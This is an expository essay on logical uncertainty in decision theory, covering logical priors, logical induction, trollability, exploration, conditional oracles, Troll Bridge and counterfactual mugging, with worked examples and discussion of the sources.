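2. Otherwise, give each action a the value Σ u × P(U=u | A=a), where the sum runs over the possible payoffs u.
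3. Take the action with the highest value, and the first such action on the list if there is a tie.

The first clause is the chicken rule with "PA refutes the action" replaced by "the action has probability 0". It guarantees that the conditional probabilities in the second clause exist, and if PA is sound, it never applies. If the agent took action a because of this clause, A=a would be true. The assignment that gives every short sentence its actual truth value would then mark A=a true. No theorem refutes this assignment if PA is sound, so it is among those that remain. There are only finitely many assignments and they have equal weight, so P(A=a) would be positive, which contradicts the clause's requirement that it be 0.

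So the first M theorems leave every action with at least one assignment. PA eventually refutes the rejected actions, since it can run the agent, but these refutations must come too late to affect P. Without the clause, this would not be guaranteed, because Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem allows fairly short self-fulfilling proofs.

Fallenstein assumes that PA can prove within the first M theorems that the payoff program halts and returns one of the listed payoffs. Every remaining assignment therefore marks exactly one payoff true, so the conditional probabilities for each action add up to 1. The original rule is more general than the version above. It chooses a policy, which is a table with an action for every possible input, and it allows several physical situations, each with its own probability p and payoff program. A policy's value is the sum of p × u × P(U=u | policy) over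 all situations and payoffs. In the driver's problem, p would represent the chances of the coin flips and P would represent the ignorance of arithmetic.

### Three sentences

A small example shows how the theorems change the values. The agent takes either action 1 or action 2, and the sentences are A=1, U=10 and U=5. These can be marked true or false in eight ways, but exactly one of the two payoffs holds, which leaves four.

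| Assignment | Weight at first | After "A=1 implies U=10" | After "A=2 implies U=5" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, U=10 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A=1, U=5 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A=2, U=10 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A=2, U=5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At first both actions are worth 7.5. The theorem "A=1 implies U=10" raises the value of action 1 to 10 and leaves action 2 at 7.5, so the agent takes action 1. Slepnev's oracle agent would have failed here because it has no provable payoff for action 2. The second theorem lowers the value of action 2 to 5, and both values then match what PA proves.

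The figure of 7.5 comes only from the list of possible payoffs. If the list also contained 100, and the agent knew only the theorem about action 1, three assignments would remain for action 2. Its value would be (100 + 10 + 5)/3, or about 38.3, and the agent would give up a certain 10 for an action that may well yield 5. The uniform prior makes an agent favor risky actions whenever the list includes a large payoff that the early theorems don't exclude.

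The first theorem also lowered the probability of action 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, even though it favored that action, because a conditional removes only assignments in which its antecedent is true. This does no harm here, since the rule uses probabilities conditional on the action, but the same effect can be used to manipulate other reasoners with true theorems.

### What happens as the limits grow

A reader of Fallenstein's proposal asked whether the probabilities approach a limit. They do if N stays fixed and M grows. There are finitely many assignments, and each one that PA refutes is refuted at some point in the list of theorems, so the probabilities stop changing after the last refutation. But the agent can't use this limit, because by then PA has proved which action the agent takes, and every other action has probability 0.

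Nobody in the discussion could say whether these limiting probabilities also converge as N grows and longer sentences are included. Fallenstein also saw no reason to expect the same answer if the two limits are taken in the other order. The limits can't be avoided by tossing a fair coin for every sentence of arithmetic and conditioning on the results forming a complete consistent extension of PA, because Fallenstein worked out that this event has probability zero.

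The reader also asked how much the probabilities depend on how sentences are written. Fallenstein suspected that, for a fixed N, a perverse notation could distort them badly. The most one could hope for was a result like the one for program length, where changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Fallenstein called this a guess, and did not claim that the uniform prior was good. The purpose was to define expected utility under logical uncertainty exactly, so that one could prove things about it.

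An agent with a uniform prior also learns very little from examples. Suppose the only sentences are a general claim and 20 of its instances. If the general claim is true, all the instances are true, but if it is false, they can be true or false in any combination. After ten instances have turned out true, 1,024 assignments remain in which the general claim is false and one in which it is true. The eleventh instance then has probability 513/1,025, barely more than 1/2. A mathematician who had checked ten cases of a simple conjecture would be more confident that the eleventh was true.

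### Demski's prior and uniform coherence

Abram Demski's prior, also from 2012, gives more weight to simple sentences. A random process draws sentences, favoring short ones, and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and with everything kept so far. P(φ) is the probability that φ is ever kept. Almost every infinite run produces a complete consistent extension of PA, so the probabilities are coherent. No program can carry out the consistency checks in full, but a program can search for contradictions up to some length. As that length grows, the program's probabilities converge to Demski's, a guarantee that Fallenstein's construction lacked.

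Convergence alone is a weak requirement. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Uniform Coherence*, a program could give a theorem any probability it liked until it found the proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. An agent needs sensible numbers before that moment. Their stronger condition concerns sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, with the nth sentence finished in a time polynomial in n. Let M_n(φ) be the probability of φ at stage n. The approximation is uniformly coherent if

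- M_n(⊥) approaches 0;
- M_n(φ_n) converges whenever each φ_n provably implies φ_(n+1);
- M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) approaches 1 whenever PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

It follows that for any quickly written sequence of theorems, M_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that φ_n can't be proved by stage n. For a sequence of ever harder decision problems, the probabilities of the competing payoffs must approach a total of 1 long before anyone can compute which payoff is right. Coherence in the limit is a special case, because one sentence repeated forever is a quickly written sequence.

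To satisfy the condition, Garrabrant and colleagues draw random programs instead of random sentences and accept or reject each program's output as a whole. If some short program prints only theorems, the sample almost certainly contains it at a late enough stage. By then, longer proof searches have ruled out the programs that contradict it, so the method accepts the short program's later sentences before they are proved. But the condition covers only what is provable about each sentence, so it doesn't require a probability of 1/10 for "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7".

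### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces such lists of conditions with a single requirement about betting. It treats the probability of φ on day n as the price of a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Each day a slow theorem-prover adds theorems to a public list, which on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that outputs an order to buy and sell shares each day, and it must write the order for day n in time polynomial in n.

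PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, so some bets are never settled. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings under every truth assignment that is propositionally consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

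Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day can lose at most 50 cents a day until the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices fail the requirement.

PA proves that the oracle agent in Newcomb's problem either one-boxes or two-boxes, but proves neither option. If shares in the two options stayed at 60 and 30 cents, a trader could spend 90 cents on one of each, and the pair would be worth $1 under every assignment still allowed. Repeating the trade would bring unlimited gains, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

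Traders' orders have to depend continuously on prices, because otherwise there may be no stable price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, traders could buy it whenever it is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. With continuous orders, there is always a price between those at which a trader buys and sells where the trader does nothing. The existence proof also relies on continuity. It combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader can't profit. This gives a computable logical inductor for PA, or for any other theory whose axioms a program can list.

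The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high infinitely often. Arguments like the one about the two actions show that the limit P_∞ is coherent. Prices also become reasonable before the proofs are found. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof. If the digits of π look random to every reasoner with comparable computing time, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

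If PA is consistent, each sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction" is a theorem, and these sentences are easy to write out, so their prices approach $1. But PA doesn't prove Con_1, so its price never approaches $1. The limit therefore violates the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can satisfy that condition and be coherent in the limit.

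### How far the limit stays from 0 and 1

An undecided sentence keeps a positive price because a trader could exploit the market if the price went to 0. Suppose a trader has one dollar and buys only shares in "the agent two-boxes". The trader spends 50 cents on a share once the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it is below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. PA never refutes the sentence, so some allowed assignment always makes every share worth $1. If the price went to 0, the number of shares, and so their possible value, would grow without limit.

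The Occam bounds of Garrabrant and colleagues say how positive the price must stay. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. There is a constant C > 0, the same for all sentences, such that

- if PA doesn't refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ));
- if PA doesn't prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

If PA is sound, both bounds hold for each of the oracle agent's two actions. The length of the agent's code doesn't matter, even though the sentence "the agent two-boxes", written out in full, describes a long program and so seems to give only a tiny bound. P_∞ is coherent, so any simpler sentence that PA proves equivalent also gives a bound. For the agent that checks one-boxing first, "Con_1 holds and Con_2 fails" is such a sentence.

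The same argument limits what the agent gains from a stronger proof system. Using PA plus Con_n moves two-boxing up to level n+1, but under a logical inductor the probability of that level can't shrink very fast as n grows. A fixed program can print the sentence describing level n when given n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits in a code that *Uniform Coherence* uses. By the first bound, level n then has probability at least C′/n² for some constant C′. This follows from the two papers together, though neither states it.

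These bounds give only a floor and a ceiling. They don't ensure that the probability of two-boxing is small, and nobody knows C for a given inductor. They also hold only in the limit. A logical inductor remains one even if all its probabilities on day 23 are replaced with nonsense. Probabilities conditional on Con_2 form a logical inductor for PA plus Con_2, so the conditional probability of two-boxing goes to 0.

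For a computable agent, the limits are 1 and 0, so the bounds don't apply. The prices can lie in between only until the theorem-prover works out what the agent does, or a trader predicts it from a pattern. The agent has to decide before then, and the theory gives no rate of convergence from which to work out the prices at that point.

### Pushing a probability around with true theorems

A textbook Bayesian learns a theorem by conditioning on it, but logical inductors don't. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) gives a reason to avoid conditioning. Someone who chooses which theorems to present can, without saying anything false, move a computable Bayesian's probability for an undecided sentence up and down forever, as close to 0 and 1 as desired.

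The simplest version, due mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that P is computable, respects propositional logic, and never assigns probability 0 to a theorem of PA. Let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, so a program could tell the two apart by computing P. No program can do that.
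2. Since t is a theorem, so is x → t. Present x → t to the Bayesian.
3. This removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which had at least half of x's probability. It removes no case where x is false. The odds of x fall by half or more.
4. Repeat with a new theorem. Ten rounds divide the odds by at least 1,024. To raise x, do the same to ¬x.

Step 3 occurred in the example with three sentences, where "A=1 implies U=10" reduced the odds of action 1 from 1:1 to 1:2. Theorems can't shift the odds under Fallenstein's prior without limit, because it has finitely many assignments and true theorems never remove the correct one. But this limit gives little protection when N is as large as 3↑↑↑3.

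Manipulation can also change the value an agent assigns to an action. Probabilities conditional on A=2 form a computable distribution, so if they give no theorem probability 0, the argument applies to U=10 as well. In that case, until the payoff is proved or refuted, the choice of theorems can move the value of action 2 almost anywhere between 5 and 10. A selection of valid proofs can therefore mislead an agent that uses probabilities, much as Slepnev's harmful searcher misled an agent with one valid proof. This can happen without an adversary, and the main concern in the post is that an agent's own theorem-prover might happen to prove theorems in a misleading order.

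In the post's first version of the theorem, the Bayesian conditions on "PA proves t" instead of t and is assumed to accept □φ → φ for every φ, but this doesn't protect it from manipulation. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches a proof that foresight doesn't either. The manipulator just presents x → y for each theorem y of PA in turn. Together, these steps multiply the odds of x by the probability, given x, that all the conditionals are provable. If that probability were positive, one could sample a complete consistent extension of PA with positive probability from a computable distribution, which is impossible. So the odds go to 0, even if the Bayesian has far more computing power than the manipulator and the order of the theorems is easy to predict. Only a Bayesian who already knows each theorem when it arrives is safe.

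Sam Eisenstat's solution, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, keeps conditioning but changes what the Bayesian conditions on. Let μ be a probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive probability. As in Demski's prior, one draws sentences from μ and skips any that contradict earlier ones, but checks only for contradictions in propositional logic. Eisenstat treats the resulting sequence as the order in which the Bayesian hears sentences. On hearing a theorem, the Bayesian conditions on the fact that it was the nth sentence heard, which carries information about how the theorem was selected as well as the theorem itself.

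As long as the announcements leave φ open, φ could be announced next, so its probability is at least μ(φ). ¬φ could also be next, so the probability of φ is at most 1 − μ(¬φ). No order of announcements can push it outside these bounds. The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the world eventually announces. If these include all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent, so by the earlier formula two-boxing again has probability P(Con_1) − P(Con_2).

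A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* thought this protection weaker than it sounds. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. The probabilities of all the others could still swing between 0.01 and 0.99. This objection seems right, and the limit is serious for an agent that constantly faces new decisions, since each one brings new action and payoff sentences. Someone would have to choose μ with those sentences in mind.

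*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* compares Eisenstat's prior with Demski's. Eisenstat's has the practical advantage that a program can compute it to any accuracy within a time known beforehand, because the draws almost certainly reach φ or ¬φ by then. Demski's needs an oracle to check consistency. But Eisenstat's prior can't give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, such as PA's induction axioms, and it must detect every propositional contradiction immediately, however hard it is to find. The post proposes a version that learns which constraints hold, but its author later found that an important constraint can end up forbidding both φ and ¬φ.

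A logical inductor avoids the problem more directly. Its probabilities converge whatever order the theorem-prover works in, because the trading argument assumes nothing about the order. However, it gives up the Bayesian rule that tomorrow's probability should equal today's conditional probability given the proof found in between. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* argues that an agent can do without this rule. Even if the agent can't predict how it will respond to a proof, it can still accept its future probabilities, meaning that if it learned today that its future self would give φ probability p, it would adopt p itself. That is enough for it to endorse the plans its future self will make.

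## Can an agent value an action it gives almost no probability?

To value an action by probability, an agent needs the conditional probability of each payoff, which is a fraction:

P(U=u | A=a) = P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the fraction for the ten is 0/0, which doesn't determine a value. This is the five-and-ten problem again. An agent that assigns the ten a value of 0 takes the five, so its certainty turns out to be correct.

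A small positive probability makes the fraction defined, but the value it gives may still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent has these beliefs about the two banknotes:

| Case | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the five | 0.999 | 5 |
| It takes the ten because of a fault, and drops the note | 0.0009 | 0 |
| It takes the ten with everything in order | 0.0001 | 10 |

If the agent takes the ten, there is a 90% chance that it has a fault, so the ten is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the agent takes the five. Yet the agent almost certainly has no fault, and without one it would get the $10 if it took the ten. Moving a probability of 0.0005 from the second row to the third would raise the value of the ten to 6 and reverse the decision. An agent that always takes the five never gets the data that could correct these numbers.

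One alternative to conditioning on the action is to put it into a model of the world by hand. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* gives an example in which conditioning gives the more accurate estimate, but warns that the conditional value can be nonsense if the agent almost certainly doesn't take the action.

The odd cases for the oracle agents are the low levels. In Fallenstein's example with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0. Action 1 therefore has a conditional value of 0, however small the probability of level 0.

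### A distribution that describes itself

The rule "take any action that has probability 0" requires the agent to refer to its own probabilities. In Fallenstein's prior, these probabilities come from a finite calculation, which arithmetic can describe. No program can compute a coherent distribution, so an agent that uses one needs a new symbol for it in the same language whose sentences are assigned probabilities. This can lead to paradoxes like those Tarski found for truth.

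MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around them, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their distribution P satisfies a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to statements that place its own values within any margin above zero, but it need not assign probability 1 to statements of their exact values. This helps with a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) lying within a millionth of 1/2,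 but only probability 1/2 to P(⌜G⌝) being below 1/2.

The principle needs its strict inequalities. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes it with "≤" in the first half. With a = 1/2 and b = 2, that version would make P assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) is above 1/2, and the contradiction would return.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such a distribution exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to compute it. This doesn't conflict with the result of Mercier and colleagues that no formula of arithmetic defines a distribution giving every arithmetical truth probability 1, because the construction adds a symbol for P instead of defining P in arithmetic. P can be certain that it is coherent, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that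 P must give probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a reflection principle stated in its own language.

Benson-Tilsen points out that the chicken rule can fail under the reflection principle. Suppose the agent takes action a whenever P(⌜A=a⌝) = 0, and suppose P(A=a) is 0. If P had an exact description of itself, it would assign probability 1 to the rule applying and so to the agent taking a, which contradicts P(A=a) = 0. But the reflection principle only makes P assign probability 1 to P(⌜A=a⌝) being smaller than every positive fraction. P can therefore treat P(⌜A=a⌝) as infinitesimal (positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number), in which case the rule doesn't apply. The actual probability is still 0, so the conditional value is undefined.

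### Forced exploration

An agent that uses a logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, can also keep taking the five when the ten pays more. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* constructs an example in which the five pays 0.5 and the ten pays 1. One trader owns most of the money in the market and makes only conditional bets, which are void if the condition is false. This trader pushes the market's estimate for the five to about 0.5 and its estimate for the ten to about 0. The agent then takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because the bet on the five is accurate and the bet on the ten is void, and it can make the same bets every day.

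A reader suggested funding other traders before each decision so that every action has a probability of at least ε. Sam Eisenstat replied that the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten. He also noted that an inductor solves this particular problem if it respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. But Garrabrant's example is meant to represent harder decisions, where the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to learn them from experience.

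Forced exploration provides that experience. The agent takes any action whose probability falls below ε, and otherwise takes the one with the higher value. Bets on the ten are then settled often enough to bankrupt the bad trader, and in the long run the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of the days. However, an action taken only to gather data can be disastrous.

Garrabrant thinks a different problem is more serious. Taking an action in order to explore can have different consequences from taking it because it looks best. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to "the agent takes the five". (The original divides everything by 1,000.) With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are roughly these:

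| The agent's habit | Probability given to the five | If it takes the five | If it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Mostly the ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The inductor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so the probability in the second column is the same whichever note the agent takes that day. The ten therefore always looks better by 5. The agent settles on the ten and earns about 11, although it would earn about 104 if it habitually took the five. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its exploratory defections are profitable because the opponent doesn't predict them.

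### Infinitesimal exploration

In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader called Gurkenglas proposed making the probability of exploring infinitesimal, so that the agent never actually loses anything by it. The agent takes its preferred note with probability 1−ε and the other with infinitesimal probability ε. It looks for a proof that its expected payoff is a particular linear function of these probabilities, and then maximises that function.

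The self-fulfilling proof no longer works in the simple case. Suppose the agent has a proof that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. It then takes the five with probability 1−ε and expects 5−5ε. Its actual expected payoff is 5(1−ε) + 10ε = 5+5ε. This infinitesimal difference makes the supposed theorem false.

Garrabrant objected that this is exploration, not just slight uncertainty, because the uncertainty would be unjustified without a real chance of taking the ten. The chance might come from an infinite sequence of private random bits, with the agent exploring only if they are all 0. The agent also needs a guarantee that nothing else in the world depends on those bits. But considering what happens when they are all 0 is then the same as setting the action from outside, so the proposal would assume a causal account of "what if" instead of supplying one.

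The payoff also needn't be linear in the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability p and wins if a predictor shows the same face. The predictor knows p and shows heads if p is below 1/2, and tails otherwise. The agent wins with probability p in the first case and 1−p in the second, so its chance of winning peaks at p = 1/2. Gurkenglas answered that each value of p should count as a separate action, and that the payoff is linear in mixtures of those actions.

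In Garrabrant's last example, two agents with the same code each choose between the two banknotes, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability of taking the ten. If PA proves that the agents always match, the payoff is 5+5p. If it also proves, through Löb's theorem, that the other agent takes the five, the payoff is 5−5p. An agent that responds to the conflict between these payoffs by taking the five completes the self-fulfilling proof. Gurkenglas replied that the agents' infinitesimal chances are separate, so PA can't prove that they always match. This reply seems to work only by again assuming that each agent has its own source of randomness, independent of everything else. Garrabrant also pointed out that if the agent instead takes an action that exposes the conflict, it is more or less following the chicken rule and hardly needs the infinitesimals.

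### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor noticed that the belief "I always take the five" is extremely unstable. As soon as the agent gives the ten any probability at all in the simple banknote problem, its conditional values are exactly right. Her *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* turns this into a decision procedure for an agent that either wins or loses. (EDT is evidential decision theory.)

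The agent asks an oracle whether it is more likely to win given action 1 or given action 0, and takes the better action. The oracle's answers can be random, and the questions are about a world that contains the oracle. Taylor calls a distribution over oracles fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Under such a distribution, the agent takes each action with positive probability, so calculating the probability of winning given either action never requires dividing by zero.

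An acceptable distribution must be the limit of two sequences, one of fully mixed distributions and a second that answers every question about the first correctly. The full definition also allows averages of such limits. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an acceptable distribution exists. In the banknote example, let the ten be a win and the five a loss. Under every distribution in the first sequence, the agent wins with probability 1 given the ten and 0 given the five. Every distribution in the second sequence therefore favours the ten with certainty, and so does the limit, so the agent takes the ten with probability 1.

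Taylor compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where a player's strategy has to make sense even if everyone occasionally makes mistakes. These mistakes are also the approach's weak point. To handle three actions, she splits the agent into two parts. The first chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. She later found an acceptable distribution in which the second part always chooses 1/2 instead of 1.

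The reason is again a small set of unusual cases. Suppose that at some stage of the sequence, the second part chooses 1 in only 0.001 of all cases, including 0.0009 in which the first part has already taken the 0. Given that the second part chooses 1, the expected payoff is 0.1, which is worse than 1/2. Further along the sequence, both numbers can shrink to 0 while their ratio stays the same. Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that matters although it has probability 0, and calls it a serious problem for multi-step decisions. She thinks that questions with more than two possible answers would fix the three-action case.

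Adding the chicken rule wouldn't be easy here. An agent that can check whether an action's probability is exactly 0, and takes the action if so, creates a liar paradox. Taylor suggests that proof-based agents avoid this paradox only because their proof systems are incomplete.

### Troll Bridge

Sometimes an agent can prove what would happen if it took an improbable action, and that proof causes the problem. In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Wading has utility 0, crossing safely has utility 10, and the explosion has utility −10. The mathematics is Eisenstat's, and the decision problem is the same as the one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, apart from the numbers. Demski thinks the story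 may be Benson-Tilsen's.

In the proof version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff and, by default, doesn't cross. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument works in PA.

1. Assume that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. PA easily proves that wading pays 0. The agent must therefore have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
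3. Either payoff conflicts with X, so PA refutes crossing. It follows that PA also proves that crossing pays 10.
4. A proof that crossing pays 10 makes the agent cross, and PA can verify this. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent therefore wades. A reader objected that Demski's wording applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The version above avoids this because crossing is part of the sentence X.

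Demski doesn't object to the refusal itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't know that its logic is consistent. But it is strange for the agent to be certain of the explosion when it ought to be unsure.

As in Fallenstein's example, a stronger proof system helps only until the problem is changed to match it. An agent that searches for proofs in PA plus Con_1 crosses safely, unless the troll checks the consistency of that system instead.

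In the probability version, the agent gives probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. It crosses if P(cross) = 0, wades if P(wade) = 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, wading in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

1. Assume that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. If P(cross) were positive, the expected payoff of crossing would be −10, because P respects the theorem X. The agent would prefer to wade.
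3. So P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed because of the first clause.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

By Löb's theorem PA again proves X, so the agent values crossing at −10 and wades. The probability it gave to the first clause does not affect this. If it gave a safe crossing a probability of 0.99, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a value of only −0.000001, although crossing would then be worth the risk at any chance of safety above about one in ten million.

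Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the troll can also punish crossing on a tie. Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. Assuming PA proves X, the agent then crosses only to explore or because of the first clause, and both lead to the explosion. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

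A reader doubted that the argument carries over to agents with limited computing power. If "provable" means provable in PA, such an agent may not have found the proof and may cross anyway. If it means found by the agent's own search, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski pointed the reader to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but acknowledged that it needs extra assumptions because a limited search may miss the right proof.

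By contrast, an agent that learns by trial and error without logical reasoning can cross forever if it starts out optimistic enough. So the chicken rule protects a logical agent from spurious proofs that it won't take an action, but it also gives the troll something to punish.

### Is the refusal a mistake?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent reasons correctly. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. Such a proof would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should therefore expect an explosion. Defenders of proof-based decision theory go further and say that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, so the problem is unfair.

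Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of later mistakes. But the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because the player expects those mistakes, and the player expects them only because the move looks foolish.

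He also conceded that the proof-based agent may be on the sensible side of this line, because it has an independent reason not to cross, which is that it never takes a risk it can't prove safe. The probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, so it has no such reason, and Demski regards its certainty as plainly wrong. However, the complaint of unfairness is also stronger in the probability version, where Demski finds the mistake clearest, because the troll reacts to the clause that made the agent cross and not just to the crossing.

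Both sides can accept the conditional "if this agent crosses, the bridge blows up" as a prediction, but they disagree about whether the agent should base its choice on it. One reader said that the conditional is right for an onlooker reasoning about the agent but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. That seems the best diagnosis, but it leaves open what the agent should use instead.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) sets out Demski's answer. On an "inferential" theory of counterfactuals, the agent can expect Y in case of X only if X logically implies Y. A "subjective" theory drops this requirement, so the agent can accept, within the argument, that PA proves X and still expect a safe crossing. Step 2 of the probability version then fails, and the rest of the proof fails with it.

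The drawback is that the agent's expectations may contradict something it can prove. A reader found this alarming. Demski accepts it because he thinks any agent whose expectations always follow logical implication will refuse to cross the troll's bridge. He wants the agent to learn its expectations from the actions it actually takes, so that many safe crossings would justify the next one. This doesn't tell the agent what to expect from an action it has never taken. A looser link between proofs and probabilities might also block the argument against crossing, but then the agent would make worse decisions if it got better at handling proofs.

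Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, while sensible probabilities take time to develop. An agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may not yet know anything useful. It would need a principled way to decide which calculations to use.

### A coin made of arithmetic

That question also arises without a troll. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor flips a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $1. On heads, it pays the agent $10, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $1.

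In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev considers a version with an arithmetical coin, such as whether the billionth digit of π is even. An agent that can't calculate the digit should pay. An agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 doesn't consider the other outcome possible, so it refuses. But if the weaker agent wrote the stronger one's program, it would want that program to pay.

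Never calculating the digit is no solution, because the agent should calculate it if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Slepnev wanted a "logical prior", a set of probabilities inherited from a designer who couldn't yet do the calculation. It has to give weight to theories that are in fact inconsistent, such as PA plus the wrong parity for the digit. He describes three attempts, developed mostly with Christiano:

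- Add axioms at random, and reject only those that lead to a short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because both a sentence and its negation may lead to one.
- Score each complete theory by the share of consistency requirements it meets, and say that φ implies ψ if the best theory with φ scores no higher than the best theory with both. PA then implies its own consistency and also its own inconsistency, since either can be added without a contradiction.
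- Draw random proofs, with probabilities that depend on their length, and keep the valid ones. P(U=u | A=a) is the share of proofs leading from A=a to U=u, among all those leading from A=a to any payoff. This also works in an inconsistent theory, so the agent can average over PA with an even digit and PA with an odd one.

The third attempt lets the agent assign conditional values without dividing by the action's probability. But in an ordinary bet, the agent would still guess instead of calculating. Slepnev's remedy, adapted from a proposal by Dai, is to have the agent choose a program to run instead of an action. The agent uses the logical prior to judge each program, then acts on what the chosen program returns.

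Suppose the agent wins $1 for naming the right parity in the ordinary bet and loses $1 for naming the wrong one. A program that guesses is worth $0, while one that calculates the digit and then bets is worth $1 under either theory. In the mugging, a program that always pays is worth $4.50. One that calculates the digit and refuses to pay on tails is worth $0, because the predictor foresees the refusal. So the agent uses the calculation to choose its bet, but doesn't let the result change its prior when comparing programs.

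This doesn't help at the troll's bridge. If PA is the only theory in the prior, every valid proof about the payoff of crossing leads to −10, so the random proofs give crossing that value too.

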